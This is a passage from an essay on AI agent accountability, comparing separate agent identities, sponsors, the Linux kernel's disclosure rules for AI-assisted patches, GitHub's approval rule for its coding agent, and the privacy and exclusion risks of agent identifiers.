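A separate identity makes an agent easier to stop, whoever is to blame for what it did. If an agent runs under Alice's login, the quickest way to cut off its database access is to lock Alice out too. If it has its own account, an administrator can suspend that account while Alice keeps working. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent identities to the process numbers in an operating system, which let an administrator stop or restrict one program without shutting down the computer.

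The benefit is greater when an agent uses many services. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that gathers recommendations across the web for a user who rarely checks on it. The agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum could block it, but it would move on to others. If it presents the same ID everywhere, the deployer can connect the complaints and shut the agent down. This works only if the deployer reads the complaints, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

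The fourth premise requires that somebody be able to stop the agent and also to fix the permissions, instructions or procedure that led to the harm, and that they have a reason to fix them. If the company makes Alice the sponsor but the IT department keeps control of the permissions, she has to explain the harm but can't change the permissions, so she is no better off than when the log named her.

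A separate identity also doesn't settle what the agent was entitled to do. As Flanagan notes, a service can know exactly which program is calling and still have little idea whether to grant the request. Even a correctly identified agent can have far too much access. But a separate identity lets the company give the agent narrower permissions than its user has, although someone still has to choose them. As long as the agent uses Alice's account, the company can't take away its power to delete customer records without taking away hers.

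A separate identity may also become an excuse. A manager who sees records-agent-7 in the log, and can't punish it, may close the case with "the agent did it". But Alice can already say the same when the agent uses her login, and that is harder to disprove. If the agent has a separate identity and a working sponsor, the manager knows whom to call. Without a sponsor, the excuse may well succeed inside the company, even where a law such as California's AB 316 would stop the company from using it as a defense against the bakery.

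As a partial substitute for punishment, Ramil and colleagues propose that each agent act under a time-limited delegation from a responsible person, with collateral pledged in advance. Whoever stands to lose the money has a reason to be careful, and an injured party could be compensated without first finding the owner. The idea suits agents that trade or buy things, because the size of the possible loss is known. It is harder to see what deposit would cover a lost customer database, and a rich company might treat the deposit as a fee.

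A separate identity alone secures only the first of the four premises, and only for acts that the agent performs under its own name. It also secures the second if it identifies the run and the records survive. The third depends on appointing a sponsor, and the fourth on giving that sponsor power. An employer could do both without changing any logins.

### Accountability without an agent identity: the Linux kernel

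The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have tried something close to that. Anyone can propose a change. The contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code, and maintainers decide whether to accept it.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a Signed-off-by line to a patch, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it meets the licensing rules, add their own Signed-off-by line, and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

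At first the rules also asked contributors to identify the agent. The Linux kernel documentation for version 7.0 asked for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and its model version. In July 2026 Christian Brauner (2026), in the patch *coding-assistants*, proposed replacing those details with the single word "LLM" (large language model). He argued that the names gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information.

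Another proposal that month was to drop the line completely, on the grounds that the data were flawed and nobody had explained their purpose. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected on the Linux kernel mailing list that the line was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel.

By October he had changed his mind. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports the figures behind a revised proposal from the developer Sasha Levin. About 10% of the 18,533 changes in the release candidates for Linux 7.3 had the line naming AI tools, although developers believed AI use was much more widespread. Many contributors didn't know about the rule and others left the line out on purpose, so a maintainer couldn't infer anything from its absence. Posch (2026) wrote in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses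 Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the proposed change seemed certain to go ahead, and by November the section on naming AI tools was gone from the documentation.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that if serious defects now appear, nobody can readily tell whether AI-generated code introduced them. That is a loss for anyone who wants to learn which tools write bad code. But the line marking AI-assisted changes couldn't have supported a fair comparison either, since the unmarked changes probably included a great deal of AI-assisted work. According to a report that LPAR quotes, maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, and agreed that contributors should explain this in the covering message rather than the permanent change log.

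The kernel's line was only a label that people had to remember to type in, and a credential that software attaches automatically would avoid that problem. The low uptake is still relevant, because a contributor who runs an agent under a personal account can omit the credential as easily as the line.

The kernel project kept the human signature, and with it a person who must answer for the code (the third premise) and can correct it (the fourth), but gave up on recording the agent. This works because a patch does nothing until a maintainer accepts it, and a maintainer can refuse further patches from someone who signs careless work. When an agent deletes customer records, no one reviews the deletion before it takes effect. A signature is also weak evidence that the signer read the code, about as weak as a click on "allow".

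Another large project, Kubernetes, requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to credit the AI as a co-author, according to a message on the Linux kernel mailing list. The project wants reviewers to know that an agent helped, without letting the agent share the responsibility.

### GitHub's rule about who may approve

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, gave its coding agent a visible identity when it launched the agent in 2025. When a developer assigns it a task, the agent works on a separate copy of the code and then proposes a change under its own name, Copilot. The change history keeps both names, listing Copilot as the author and the developer as co-author.

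On GitHub, the agent can't approve or merge its own work. If a project requires an approval, the developer who assigned the task can't give it either. A check that compared only account names would allow that approval, because the developer and the agent have different accounts. GitHub can enforce the rule because its own service starts the agent and records who asked.

The separate identity helps here, though mostly because GitHub combined it with a rule about who can approve changes. If Alice runs a different coding agent on her laptop, the change appears under her name alone. Another developer must still approve it if the project requires approval, but the reviewer may wrongly assume that Alice wrote the code and understands it. The rule has no effect in a project that doesn't require approval.

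| Arrangement | Is the agent named? | Which person answers? | What gives the arrangement force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | No longer required in the change log | The person who signs the patch | Maintainers can refuse the patch |
| GitHub's coding agent | Yes, as author | The developer who assigned the task, and the approver | The requester's approval doesn't count |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Yes, in a company directory | The sponsor, with an owner for technical matters | Administrators can restrict or disable the agent |

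Each arrangement depends on a gatekeeper with the power to refuse something. A company that copied Microsoft's directory without that power would have a list of agents and people that had no effect on them.

### What an identity reveals about its user

Identifiers for agents put users' privacy at risk even if nobody misuses the agent. Flanagan lists tasks a person might reasonably give an agent, such as finding affordable housing, buying gifts, managing a medical condition, or working out whether they can afford to retire. Each service sees only one task unless a shared identifier lets the services combine them into a profile. Flanagan notes that identifying the software as an agent needn't identify its user, but the information that services exchange in order to trust the agent could make the user identifiable.

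Even if an agent's ID is a random identifier with no name attached, the times and details of the agent's activities may be enough to work out who its user is, according to Chan and colleagues. They also expect pressure to attach more information to IDs once they exist. Advertisers or political campaigns, they add, could follow a long-lived agent and try to influence what it recommends to its user.

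A shop can hold a customer accountable without knowing the customer's name. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (November 2026) describes a common problem in which agents act for millions of people but servers see only an intermediary. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports one response, a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act on one account behind a shared agent. If one of the agent's customers abuses a shop's returns policy, the shop can restrict that customer's hashed ID and continue serving the others.

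A pseudonym like this could be combined with a rule for revealing the customer behind it after serious harm. The company that runs the agent would keep a record of which customer each code belongs to. A shop that had lost money to fraud would show its evidence to a court, and the court could order the company to reveal the name behind that one code. The shop could then pursue that customer, and the other customers would stay anonymous to it.

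A pseudonym seems good enough for ordinary shopping, on a few conditions. The code has to differ from shop to shop, or it becomes another tracking identifier. The company has to keep the table linking codes to users long enough for a claim and then delete it, and someone other than the shop has to decide when to open it. The table is still a weakness because, as Chan and colleagues warn, attackers could steal such a database and an overreaching government could demand it. A pseudonym also works poorly for someone who runs an agent at home, because the only person holding the table is the one a court would want to find.

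Within a company, there is less reason to hide who gave an agent its task, since the employer already logs what its staff do.

### When identification leads to exclusion

A service can easily refuse an agent that identifies itself, even if the agent's user has every right to use the service. Flanagan mentions people who use an agent to navigate websites because of a disability. If a shop blocks every declared agent, such a customer still has a valid account but may have no practical way to use it. The shop may have a commercial motive for blocking agents. Flanagan observes that an agent challenges some business models when it compares prices and buys exactly what its user needs, without the user seeing an advertisement or an offer to upgrade.

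Websites also have a case. Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, argues that they bear the burden of nearly all of the 14 problems it attributes to agents, as Rijo reports. A small forum shouldn't have to serve a million automated requests just because a human is behind each one. But limiting the number of requests would solve that problem without affecting the disabled customer's agent.

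Chan and colleagues suggest that services handling financial transactions could admit agents without IDs but limit them more tightly. ID requirements would apply only where an agent can have a large effect, such as by moving substantial sums or contacting people. They also worry that users who run their own agents might be locked out or forced to buy from a large deployer. Their model for avoiding this is Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for any website to get a security certificate automatically.

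Excluding agents that identify themselves is unfair to their users. It also undermines the first premise because it rewards agents that pass for their users, as in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. A service that wants agents to identify themselves has to offer some form of access to those that do, but the identity standards don't require this.

### The missing measurements

Nobody appears to have measured whether separate identities make people more accountable. The industry surveys record whether companies say they could trace an agent's actions, but don't compare the outcomes of real incidents at companies with and without separate identities. Laboratory tests count blocked attacks. The Linux figures are unusually concrete, but they count labeled changes, and the developers had no reliable count of how many changes should have been labeled.

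A correlation between separate agent identities and better incident handling would be hard to interpret. A company that gives each agent an identity is probably also more careful about permissions and incident reviews, and that care might explain the better handling.

Researchers could test whether separate identities improve accountability by giving two groups of investigators the same staged incidents. One group would get logs that show only "user=alice", and the other would get logs that identify the agent and its run. The researchers could measure how long each group took, how often it blamed the wrong person, and whether it found the setting that caused the harm. Some of the second group could also get a current list of sponsors, to separate the effect of the identity from that of having someone to call. A company could run a smaller test by picking 20 of its agents, calling their listed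 sponsors, and counting how many can explain what the agent did yesterday and switch it off.

Until someone does this, the case for separate identities rests on reasoning about what each arrangement records. The table applies the five questions about Alice's deletions to the four ways of giving an agent access, assuming that the receiving service logs all the information sent to it.

| How the agent gets in | Who performed the act? | Whose authority was used? | Who decided on it? | Who must explain it? | Who must pay? |
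|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's password or browser session | The log names Alice, even if the agent acted | Alice's | Not shown | Not shown, though suspicion falls on Alice | Not shown |
| Alice's account on her own laptop | Remote logs name Alice; the laptop may have the agent's transcript | Alice's | The transcript may show what she asked for | Not shown, though suspicion falls on Alice | Not shown |
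| A token that Alice granted | The agent, if a field names it | Alice's, within the token's limits | The grant shows what she allowed, not whether she chose this act | Alice for the grant; nobody for the system's settings | Not shown |
| A separate agent identity | The agent, and the run if the identifier is that specific | The agent's own permissions, and Alice's if the request carries them | Not shown unless someone recorded the task | The sponsor, if the company appointed one and kept the record current | Not shown; contracts and the law of liability decide |
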